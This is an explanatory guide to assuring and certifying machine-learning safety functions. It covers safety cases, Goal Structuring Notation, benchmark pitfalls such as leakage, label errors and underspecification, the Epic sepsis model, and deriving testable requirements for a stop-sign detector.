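# How machine-learning functions are certified: safety arguments for quality teams and regulators

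## What is a learned function, and who has to accept it?

A learned function is a system component that developers train on data instead of programming by hand. Such functions find road signs in a self-driving car's camera images, interpret medical scans, and look for damage on bridges and pipelines. Where a failure could hurt someone, the developer has to persuade safety and quality assessors, both in the company and at an outside authority, that the product is safe enough before it goes into use. Both groups have decades of practice in judging ordinary software, but much of that practice relies on documents and checks that are not available in the usual form for a learned function.

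Programmers write the rules in ordinary software, whereas machine learning derives them from examples. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach deductive and the second inductive. A stop-sign detector shows why developers would choose the inductive approach. A single high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and nobody knows how to write rules that pick out a stop sign from those numbers in every light and from every angle.

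Developers collect images, have people mark the signs in them, and use supervised learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set as a list of pairs, T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is its label. For a detector, the label gives the position and type of every sign. The developers assume that some unknown function f links images to their correct labels, and they look for a function h that approximates f. They define a loss, which measures how far h's answers are from the correct ones, and a program adjusts h's parameters until the loss is small. They want h to generalise, meaning that it gives correct answers on images outside the training set, but a small loss on the training images does not guarantee this. The paper covers functions trained in this way before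 release and excludes large language models.

### How programmed software gains acceptance

Aviation has the most thoroughly documented practice. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes how it works under DO-178C, the guidelines that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises as an acceptable way to show that aircraft software meets its regulations. Engineers first analyse what could go wrong with the aircraft and derive system requirements for each function that software will perform. Programmers then refine these into high-level software requirements, more detailed specifications and finally executable code. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and fewer for less critical software. For some objectives, the checkers must be independent of the development team.

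Reviewers first check that the written requirements are accurate, unambiguous, verifiable and consistent with one another. Engineers then trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. They trace in both directions to find requirements that nobody has implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Reviewers also read the code.

Coverage measures show how much of the program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires every statement to run at least once. DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage for the most critical aircraft software, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes if a stop sign is ahead and the car is moving. One test makes both conditions true, and two more each make a different condition false. If the program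 brakes only in the first test, the tests have covered that decision.

This approach has a very good record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty software requirements. He also noted that DO-178C doesn't explicitly explain why meeting all its objectives should make software safe. Confidence in the objectives comes largely from experience with earlier aircraft. This experience is weaker evidence when software is built differently, and learned functions differ at the requirements stage, where the faults behind those incidents arose.

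### What data take away

A developer can still write that the car must stop at stop signs, but no document specifies which patterns of pixels count as a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues observe that representative data sets take the place of detailed specifications, and Tambon and colleagues conclude that the specification must now include the data and the learning process as well as the code. Gaps in such a specification are hard to see. For example, a reviewer who reads only the requirements document will not notice if the training images include no signs half covered in snow.

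Tracing also stops at the detector. An engineer cannot trace a requirement to anything inside it, because no particular parameter is responsible for recognising a sign behind a branch. Tracing upward, from the code to the requirements, is a bigger problem. DO-178C calls for confidence that the executable code contains no unintended functionality. Tracing provides that confidence for ordinary code because every piece can be traced to a requirement, but nobody can do this for millions of fitted parameters.

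Code review still finds errors in the programs that train and run the network, since both are ordinary software. But the behaviour that matters for safety depends on the parameters, which people cannot read as they read a rule. Code coverage is the least useful check, because it can be high even when little of that behaviour has been tested. One image typically passes through every layer, so a single test can run nearly all of the code without showing how the network will respond to the next image.

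A learned function can miss a sign without having a defect in the usual sense. Tambon and colleagues remark that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended.

Paterson and colleagues call the established methodologies for traditional software "not applicable" to machine-learning components. That is fair for the inside of the component, but many of the established methods still apply around it. Engineers still analyse hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, control versions, keep the people who check the work separate from those who build it, and test the ordinary code. Paterson and colleagues' own method, AMLAS, starts from safety requirements that conventional hazard analysis produces.

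### The safety case

A developer who has no accepted list of checks to follow has to explain why the available evidence is enough. DO-178C itself permits alternative methods if the applicant supplies a rationale, and it lists an explicit argument from evidence to claims as one way to present that rationale.

A safety case consists of a safety argument and its evidence, and it has to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The safety argument links a top claim, through smaller claims, to the evidence. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction without stopping. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as road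 types, weather and light. The top claim is limited to acceptable risk within that domain. A detector that is acceptably safe on town roads in daylight may be unsafe on a motorway at night, so a safety case for the town supports no claim about the motorway.

The term "safety case" can mean a line of reasoning or a whole set of documents. The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses it for all the documentation that demonstrates safety. In either sense, a safety case does not prove that a system is safe. Rushby calls the arguments inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. He notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure the strength of that support, so evaluation remains largely a matter of judgement.

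### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram, so that people can see its parts and judge it more easily. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines the notation. It was published by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' association. The table shows GSN's six main elements in a small argument with three claims about the stop-sign detector.

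| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | G1: The risk that the car enters a stop-sign junction without stopping is acceptably low. |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | Operating domain: town roads, daylight, dry weather or light rain |
| Strategy | The reasoning that connects a claim to smaller claims | Argument over two causes of the hazard: a missed sign and a failure to brake |
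| Justification | A reason for using this claim or strategy | The vehicle's hazard analysis identifies these two causes. |
| Assumption | A statement deliberately left without support | Every such junction has a sign that is visible from the road. |
| Goal | A smaller claim | G2: The detector reports stop signs in time for the car to stop, with acceptably few misses. |
| Goal | A smaller claim | G3: The car stops when the detector reports a stop sign. |
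| Solution | A reference to evidence | For G2, results on test images that the developers never saw; for G3, results of braking trials |

In the diagram, arrows with solid heads mean "supported by". They run from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its solution. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context, the assumption and the justification. No chain of arrows may loop back, because a claim would then support itself.

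An author who draws this structure asserts that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1, and a reader can now challenge that step directly. The assumption is easy to challenge because branches grow over signs in summer, and an assessor might insist that the developer turn it into a goal with its own evidence. The context applies to everything beneath its claim, so if all the test images come from motorways, they do little to support G2, however good the results. An assessor might also ask what happens when the detector reports a sign where none exists and the car brakes without cause, which is a separate hazard that G1 does not cover.

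In this example, the learned function makes G2 harder to support than G3. Engineers can support G3 largely with the methods they already use for brakes and programmed software, but those methods are not sufficient for G2.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that the notation for drawing an argument only documents what its author asserts, and that readers have to decide whether the support is adequate.

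### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. According to Rushby, the industry began using safety cases for reactor designs after the fire, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Feakins and colleagues also date their formal introduction to 1965. They are now required by a condition of the site licence, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains. Other industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. When an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended them for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that notifiable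 accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade, though it is hard to tell from that figure alone how much of the fall was due to safety cases.

Early safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor type that used computers for its emergency shutdown. They found no good way to fit computers into such a narrative, so they required an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. Most arguments were still long prose, and reviewers had to work out the reasoning for themselves. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, in a project with Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and other companies. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account prepared for the UK's national assessment of university research, reports that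 the industrial users wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail.

### Who accepts the function, and what they approve

An assessor is someone who judges the safety case but did not build the function. Assessors inside the company can ask for the training data, the failed experiments and access to the people who ran them, but they share an employer, and usually a deadline, with the developers. An outside authority depends on what the developer submits or what it can demand, but it can keep the product off the market or the road. Tambon and colleagues quote a definition of certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance of conformity with specified requirements. By that definition, internal acceptance is never certification, however strict the assessors are. Whoever assesses the function, the company must still make its own decision. In established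 safety practice, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

An authority may approve a product, a process or an organisation, and developers run into trouble when they treat one kind of approval as another. When the FAA certifies a new aircraft type, it approves a product. The FAA and the manufacturer settle which regulations apply to the design, add special conditions where the design is unusual (the Boeing 787 received one on the protection of its data networks), and agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance.

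Process approval concerns how the developer built the product. Many DO-178C objectives are of this kind, since they require plans, reviews and version control. The UK nuclear industry uses the term "production excellence" for the demonstration of good control over development. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) describes it as one of two supports for a safety submission to the regulator.

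Approving an organisation means judging whether a company is fit to do the work at all. Before ONR licenses a nuclear site, it assesses whether the applicant is capable and has sufficient resources, according to *Legal framework of nuclear power*, a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only a corporate body can hold such a licence, and the holder cannot transfer it, so a new operator of the site does not inherit the old one's approval.

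Long experience with programmed software allows an authority to treat a disciplined process as some evidence of a sound product. Learned functions have much less of that history. A company may have an excellent quality management system (the documented procedures by which it develops, checks, releases and changes its products), follow every procedure, and still train a detector that misses signs at dusk. Good test results for one detector also do not show that the company would notice if the next version were worse. An assessor who looks for the evidence beneath G2 and finds only a certificate for the supplier's procedures still has no measurement of how often the detector misses a sign.

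## Why does a high benchmark score not show that a function is safe?

Suppose the developer reports that the detector found 99% of the stop signs in a benchmark, a fixed set of test images with known answers and a scoring rule. Developers usually pick the test images at random from the same collection as the training images and keep them out of training. The test images are new to the detector, but they come from the same cameras, roads and seasons as the training images.

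D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain what such a test supports in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Let P be the probability distribution that both sets of images come from. The expected loss of a detector h is R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where ℓ is the loss and the average is over pairs of images and labels (x, y) from P. The average loss on the test images estimates R(h), so a low value supports a claim that the detector will perform well on average on future images from P. It also rules out a detector that has only memorised its training images. But G2 is about missed signs that send a car into a junction, anywhere in the operating domain, so it can be false even when the average loss on images like those in the test is very low.

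### What an average hides

An average over signs counts every miss equally. Suppose a detector misses 100 of the 10,000 signs in a benchmark. If those were all distant signs that it would have detected a second later, the car would still stop every time. If they were all signs behind branches, and the benchmark has only 120 of those, the detector hardly works in a situation that drivers meet all summer. The score is 99% in both cases. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors, also mixes in false detections and position errors, which makes the dangerous misses even harder to see.

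Splitting the results by subgroup helps if the subgroups are large enough. D'Amour and colleagues did this for a model that classifies skin conditions from photographs, using a standard scale of skin types. One of the darker types, type V, had 109 images, less than 3% of the test set. A model could misclassify all of them and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy. The researchers also considered 109 images too few for a reliable estimate, so a separate score for type V would have been weak evidence of how the model performs on that group.

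Developers often publish no subgroup results. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) looked at 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. Only 13 of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study. One of those studies gave information by sex and two gave it by age.

### Wrong labels and leaked answers

The correct answers, or labels, in a benchmark come from people or from records, and some are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks, then had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them did not change the ranking of the models, so the benchmarks still worked for choosing between models.

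Wrong labels matter for a safety claim because the claim depends on the function's actual error rate. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, a function that always gives the true answer scores 96.7%, and one that scores 99% must be reproducing most of the labellers' mistakes. Developers of a safety function can pay for more careful labelling than those benchmarks had, but they can't claim an error rate of one in a thousand if more than one in a thousand of their labels are wrong.

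Leakage also raises scores. It happens when information about the test answers reaches the function during training, or when the test inputs contain information that will not be available in use. The first kind is easy to cause by accident with video, because neighbouring frames show the same sign from almost the same place, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The detector is then tested on a sign it was trained on. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), which compares five models for detecting leukaemia, avoids the equivalent medical problem by never including the same person in both training and test data. The developer of a road-sign detector can do the same by splitting the data by place instead of by frame.

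### Right answers from irrelevant cues

In shortcut learning, a function gets the right answer from a cue that happens to accompany that answer in the data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case, reported by Winkler and others in 2019, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. A doctor who used the network for a first opinion would show it lesions without ink, so the cue would be missing.

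A random test set cannot expose a network's reliance on the ink, because the ink is in the test photographs too. A network that used the ink could even score higher than one that used only the skin, if the doctors knew things about the patient that the photograph does not show. Choosing the model with the best score would then select the one that is worse for patients.

A stop-sign detector could learn a similar shortcut from the white line across the road at most junctions. A developer can check for this by painting out the line in test images and seeing whether the detector still reports the sign. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation, in which the tester changes one thing that should not affect the answer and checks whether it does. This method only finds shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

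### The Epic sepsis model

Problems with labels, leakage and shortcuts can combine in one product, as they did in a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

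Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

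In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

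The drop to 0.63 does not measure the effect of this leak alone, because the researchers also changed the definition of sepsis and tested the model at their own hospital. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Other hospitals got different results from Michigan's, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the external tests of this version. Because the score depended so much on the hospital and the definition of sepsis, it would be hard to name one true score for the model.

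Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained model that uses a clinical definition of sepsis, though its inputs still include the medication patients receive. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it across 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. To check whether it still depended on clinicians' suspicions, they moved the comparison back to the first relevant order a clinician had placed. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version seems to depend much less on those suspicions.

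The sepsis model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 across the four systems, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. But AUC does not depend on an alert level, and a hospital has to choose one. When the researchers set the level at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The required level ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients than it expected. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, where sepsis was more common.

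### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was developed on and those it receives in use. It can exist on the day of release, for example if the developer collected images in one town and the car drives in another, or if production cars have a different camera. D'Amour and colleagues measured its effect on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger BiT. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, and tested them on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and on the same photographs with simulated damage at the highest setting. The table gives each classifier's average accuracy across its copies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

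| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

These models date from 2020 and the image damage is severe, so a current detector probably wouldn't lose this much in drizzle. Still, ResNet-50 lost about 15 points to brightness and about 66 to motion blur, and a developer could not have predicted either loss from its score of 75.9%. BiT lost much less to blur, but that too was discovered only through testing.

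Engineers often fill the gaps between tests by interpolation. If a bridge safely carries five tonnes and twenty tonnes, they can be confident about ten. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, argues that interpolation seldom works for learned functions because their output can change abruptly between similar inputs. A detector that finds a sign in light rain and in heavy rain may still miss it in moderate rain. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give enough confidence when the inputs are as varied as images. This conclusion concerns safety functions in nuclear plants, where the demands are very high, but the difficulty with interpolation applies to roads as well.

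### Equal scores, different functions

The figures in brackets show a separate problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many different functions that score about equally well on the test set. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. Their accuracy varied by about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary photographs and by more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones.

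Picking the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs would not have helped, because that score correlated only weakly with accuracy on damaged images, and the researchers could not distinguish the correlation from zero. The copies also made different mistakes. Although their overall scores were almost identical, any two copies disagreed, on average, on 16% of the ordinary photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical model. They trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values. The copies performed much alike on images from the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, their results varied more, and a statistical test showed that the smaller number of images from that camera was unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two copies that gave equally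 trustworthy probabilities on the familiar cameras differed clearly on the new one. A clinic that bought the new type of camera could not have told from the standard test which copy it had received. The evidence for the skin model was weaker, because chance could account for the variation between copies on three of the four skin types tested.

Researchers have started to account for the variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds it to a method for estimating how often claims that one medical-imaging model outperforms another are false, though the paper describes this work as preliminary. The leukaemia benchmark reports the average and spread of results over three seeds for each of its three deep networks. An average over seeds describes the training process, but a car uses one particular set of parameters, so the stress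 tests have to be run on that set.

### What recalls add

Medical device recalls offer an indirect way to check whether devices with better evidence before release have fewer problems afterwards. Most AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require prospective testing on people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 such devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance.

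Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch early. Large companies may also have more devices in use, and so more chances to discover a fault. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

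Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but this difference shrank considerably once the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the gap between them. The two studies drew on largely the same FDA list, so they do not independently confirm each other.

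Recalls are also an imprecise measure of how well a learned function works. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 12% of the products that combined software with hardware and 2% of those that were software alone, so some of the faults may have been unrelated to machine learning. The most common type of problem among the recalled devices concerned how people used them, which a test on stored images would not have found, however good its labels were. Together, the studies give a regulator some reason to ask for clinical evidence, but they don't show that such evidence prevents recalls.

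### "It does better than the experts"

A developer may argue that if a function makes fewer mistakes than the people who do the task now, such as drivers who miss stop signs or doctors who miss sepsis, it should go into use whatever its weaknesses, because keeping it out means accepting more harm. This is a serious argument, and demanding perfection doesn't answer it. Whether it succeeds depends on how the developer compared the function with people.

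When the second Epic model correctly flagged patients, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. Those figures exclude the 40% of cases it missed at the chosen alert level. Wong, Currey and colleagues also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and clinicians still had to treat them.

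Another gap in the cases may make the model look less accurate than it is. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it did not count the model as correct when it detected sepsis that clinicians had missed.

What a score shows depends on the conditions of the test as much as on the cases in it. The sepsis model was already sending alerts during the study, so some of the orders counted as signs that clinicians themselves suspected sepsis may have been responses to those alerts. Clinicians also have to deal with false alarms. Staff would have had to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital needs to know whether patients do better when clinicians have the model than when they don't, and developers have rarely measured this. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually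 tested on patient outcomes* reports that the great majority of AI devices the FDA has cleared have no linked prospective study of patient outcomes.

The hardest part of judging a stop-sign detector's safety may be the kind of error it makes. Suppose drivers miss 10 signs in 1,000 and the detector misses 5. The drivers' misses are scattered, because one driver is tired and another is looking at a cyclist. The detector's misses might all be signs with the low sun behind them. Every car in the fleet has the same parameters, so every car that reaches such a junction on a clear morning may drive through without stopping. A driver who overlooks a sign may still slow down on seeing the junction, while a car that relies on the detector might not. The detector could therefore cause more crashes than the drivers, even though it misses half as many signs.

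A developer can answer these objections by testing drivers and the detector at the same junctions, in the light and weather of the operating domain, and counting the misses that would have put someone in danger. If the detector still does better than the drivers, an assessor needs a good reason to refuse it, because drivers will keep missing signs in the meantime.

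## How is a hazard turned into a requirement the model can be tested against?

An assessor who knows that a detector misses 5 stop signs in 1,000 still needs to know how many misses are acceptable. Safety engineers work out that limit for the whole car, without reference to machine learning, and then translate it into a score the model must reach on test images. If they translate it badly, the model can pass its test while the car still enters too many junctions without stopping.

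Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how to turn a hazard into a testable requirement for a road-sign detector. BSI, the British standards body, published the example to show how to apply an international specification for AI in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues use the same example with slightly different wording. The numbers in the example are illustrative, not recommended limits.

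The hazard is that a car enters a junction without stopping because its detector missed the sign. Engineers first set a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure. Paterson and colleagues suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, which is one of several rules a developer could use.

### How much risk is tolerable?

An acceptance criterion sets how much remaining risk is tolerable. A common one in Britain is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. If a cheap second camera would halve the number of missed signs, the developer has to fit it. The rule becomes stricter as technology improves. It applies only below an upper limit, above which the risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce.

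Another criterion requires a new system to be at least as safe as the comparable system it replaces. Railway engineers call this GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It suits a new signalling system that replaces an old one, but the first car to read stop signs by itself has no technical predecessor to compare it with. A stricter rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), lets a system add only very slightly to people's existing risk of death, and a learned function may be unable to meet it.

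Automated cars are usually compared with human drivers, and a positive risk balance means that they cause fewer crashes on average than those drivers do. An ISO technical report defined the term in 2020, and ISO (2025) has since replaced that report with a specification, ISO/TS 5083. The comparison depends heavily on which drivers the developer chooses, because a group that includes drunk and exhausted drivers is much easier to beat than a group of sober, attentive ones. The average can also improve while one group, such as cyclists, is worse off. A new fleet has driven too few miles for anyone to measure the balance accurately.

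Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a conference preview, describes a proposal to go further and target effectively no incidents across a fleet, on the grounds that all four criteria are inconsistent with the incident statistics of mature safety-critical car systems. Fleet size affects whether a limit seems tolerable. At one missed sign per 1,000 miles, a car driven 10,000 miles a year would miss ten signs a year, and a million such cars would miss ten million.

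Developers often cannot look up the right criterion for acceptable risk. *4.2 Risk acceptance*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, notes that some regulatory regimes have very clear criteria, such as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), while others may need a more ad hoc justification. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* proposes 12 readiness criteria for releasing an automated driving system, so a good result on one of them would not be enough.

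A safety case can also argue both that the detector's error rate is below a fixed limit, taken for example from the comparison with human drivers, and that the remaining risk is ALARP. The fixed limit is needed because the best detector anyone can build today may still be too dangerous. Without the ALARP requirement, a developer who met a limit of 5 misses in 1,000 could stop there, even if another week's work would reduce the figure to 3.

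These claims need different evidence. For the fixed limit, the developer needs a final test on data not used in development, with a stated level of confidence. For example, the developer might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a detector that exceeds the limit. For ALARP, the developer needs records of the attempts to improve the detector and the reason for stopping, such as several rounds of tuning that brought almost no gain. An assessor can challenge the ALARP claim more easily because there is little evidence yet on how much each kind of improvement reduces risk.

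### From missed signs to camera frames

Suppose the chosen criterion allows one missed stop sign per 1,000 miles, and the car passes 200 stop signs in that distance. The car may then miss 1 sign in 200.

The car can still recognise a sign that the detector misses in one frame, because its decision software combines the detector's answers across a stream of camera frames. Engineers have to decide how many detections the software needs and how far from the sign it needs them. The distance depends on the car's speed and on how well it brakes in the worst road conditions. A car travelling at speed v and braking gently, at a = 3 m/s², stops in a distance of v²/2a, which is about 32 metres from 50 km/h and 82 metres from 80 km/h. A detection at 80 metres would therefore be early enough at 50 km/h but too late for gentle braking at 80 km/h.

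From this kind of analysis, Hawkins and Paterson and colleagues arrive at three system safety requirements for the detector.

| Requirement | What the detector must do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the car's path, in the correct place, in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of one | The car enters a junction without stopping. |
| SR2 | Report a stop sign where none exists with a probability below 1% in each frame | The car brakes without cause and another vehicle hits it from behind. |
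| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position | The car obeys a sign meant for another road, such as a motorway exit. |

The table uses Paterson and colleagues' wording of SR2. Hawkins writes that the detector shall not detect a non-existent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", which a reader could take literally to allow false detections in 99% of frames. An engineer would guess the intention, but a tester needs wording with only one meaning. Neither work shows how the 95%, the 1% or the 1.2 metres was calculated from a tolerable number of misses, so an assessor would have to ask for the calculation.

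### From camera frames to a model score

The model draws rectangles on the image, called bounding boxes, rather than reporting positions in metres. It gives each box a type of sign and a confidence value. The ML safety requirements restate SR1 to SR3 in terms of that output. Both works use mean average precision (mAP) because it reflects all three requirements in a single number.

Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the model reports. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box sufficiently. Testers measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the developer lowers the confidence at which the model reports a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision p against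 recall r:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a different safety measure, explains that AP is calculated for one type of object and mAP is the mean AP over all types.

MLR1 requires an mAP of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. MLR2 requires the model to satisfy MLR1 across the following conditions.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
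| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Paterson and colleagues describe two ways to check that the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the system safety requirements. Experts can review the ML requirements, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector only just meets them and observe how the car behaves. Simple arithmetic is enough to reveal some gaps between the two sets of requirements.

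### Can a detector pass the test and still be unsafe?

The calculations in this part are independent checks and do not come from Hawkins or Paterson and colleagues.

A detector can meet MLR1 and still fail SR1. For example, a detector might find 90% of the signs in the test images with no false detections, but never find the other 10% at any confidence level. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond that, so its AP would be 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, which meets MLR1. If the test images are typical frames taken within 80 metres of a sign, the detector would miss the sign in 10% of frames, twice as many as SR1 allows.

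The words "in detecting a stop sign" suggest that MLR1 refers to the AP for stop signs alone. If a tester instead averaged the AP over 40 types of sign, a detector could pass with 0.92 on the other 39 types and only 0.12 on stop signs.

It is also difficult to tell from the score whether SR3 is met. MLR1 does not specify how much overlap counts as a correct detection, but an IoU of 0.5 is a common choice. Suppose the car uses the size of a sign's box to estimate how far away the sign is. For a sign 80 metres away, the model could draw a box with half the correct area and still reach an IoU of 0.5. The car would then place the sign at 113 metres, 33 metres too far away. To keep the error below 1.2 metres, the IoU would have to be about 0.97. A car that takes distances from a map or a laser scanner could avoid this problem, but its developer would need to show that separately.

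Both works note that someone has to relate IoU to metres. They propose calculating distances from the video and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP limit also violates SR3. For safety, the developer needs to show the converse, that position errors that violate SR3 also make the model fail MLR1. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes the related criticism that overlap measures for three-dimensional boxes treat many kinds of error alike, although a box that falls short on the side of an obstacle facing the car is especially dangerous.

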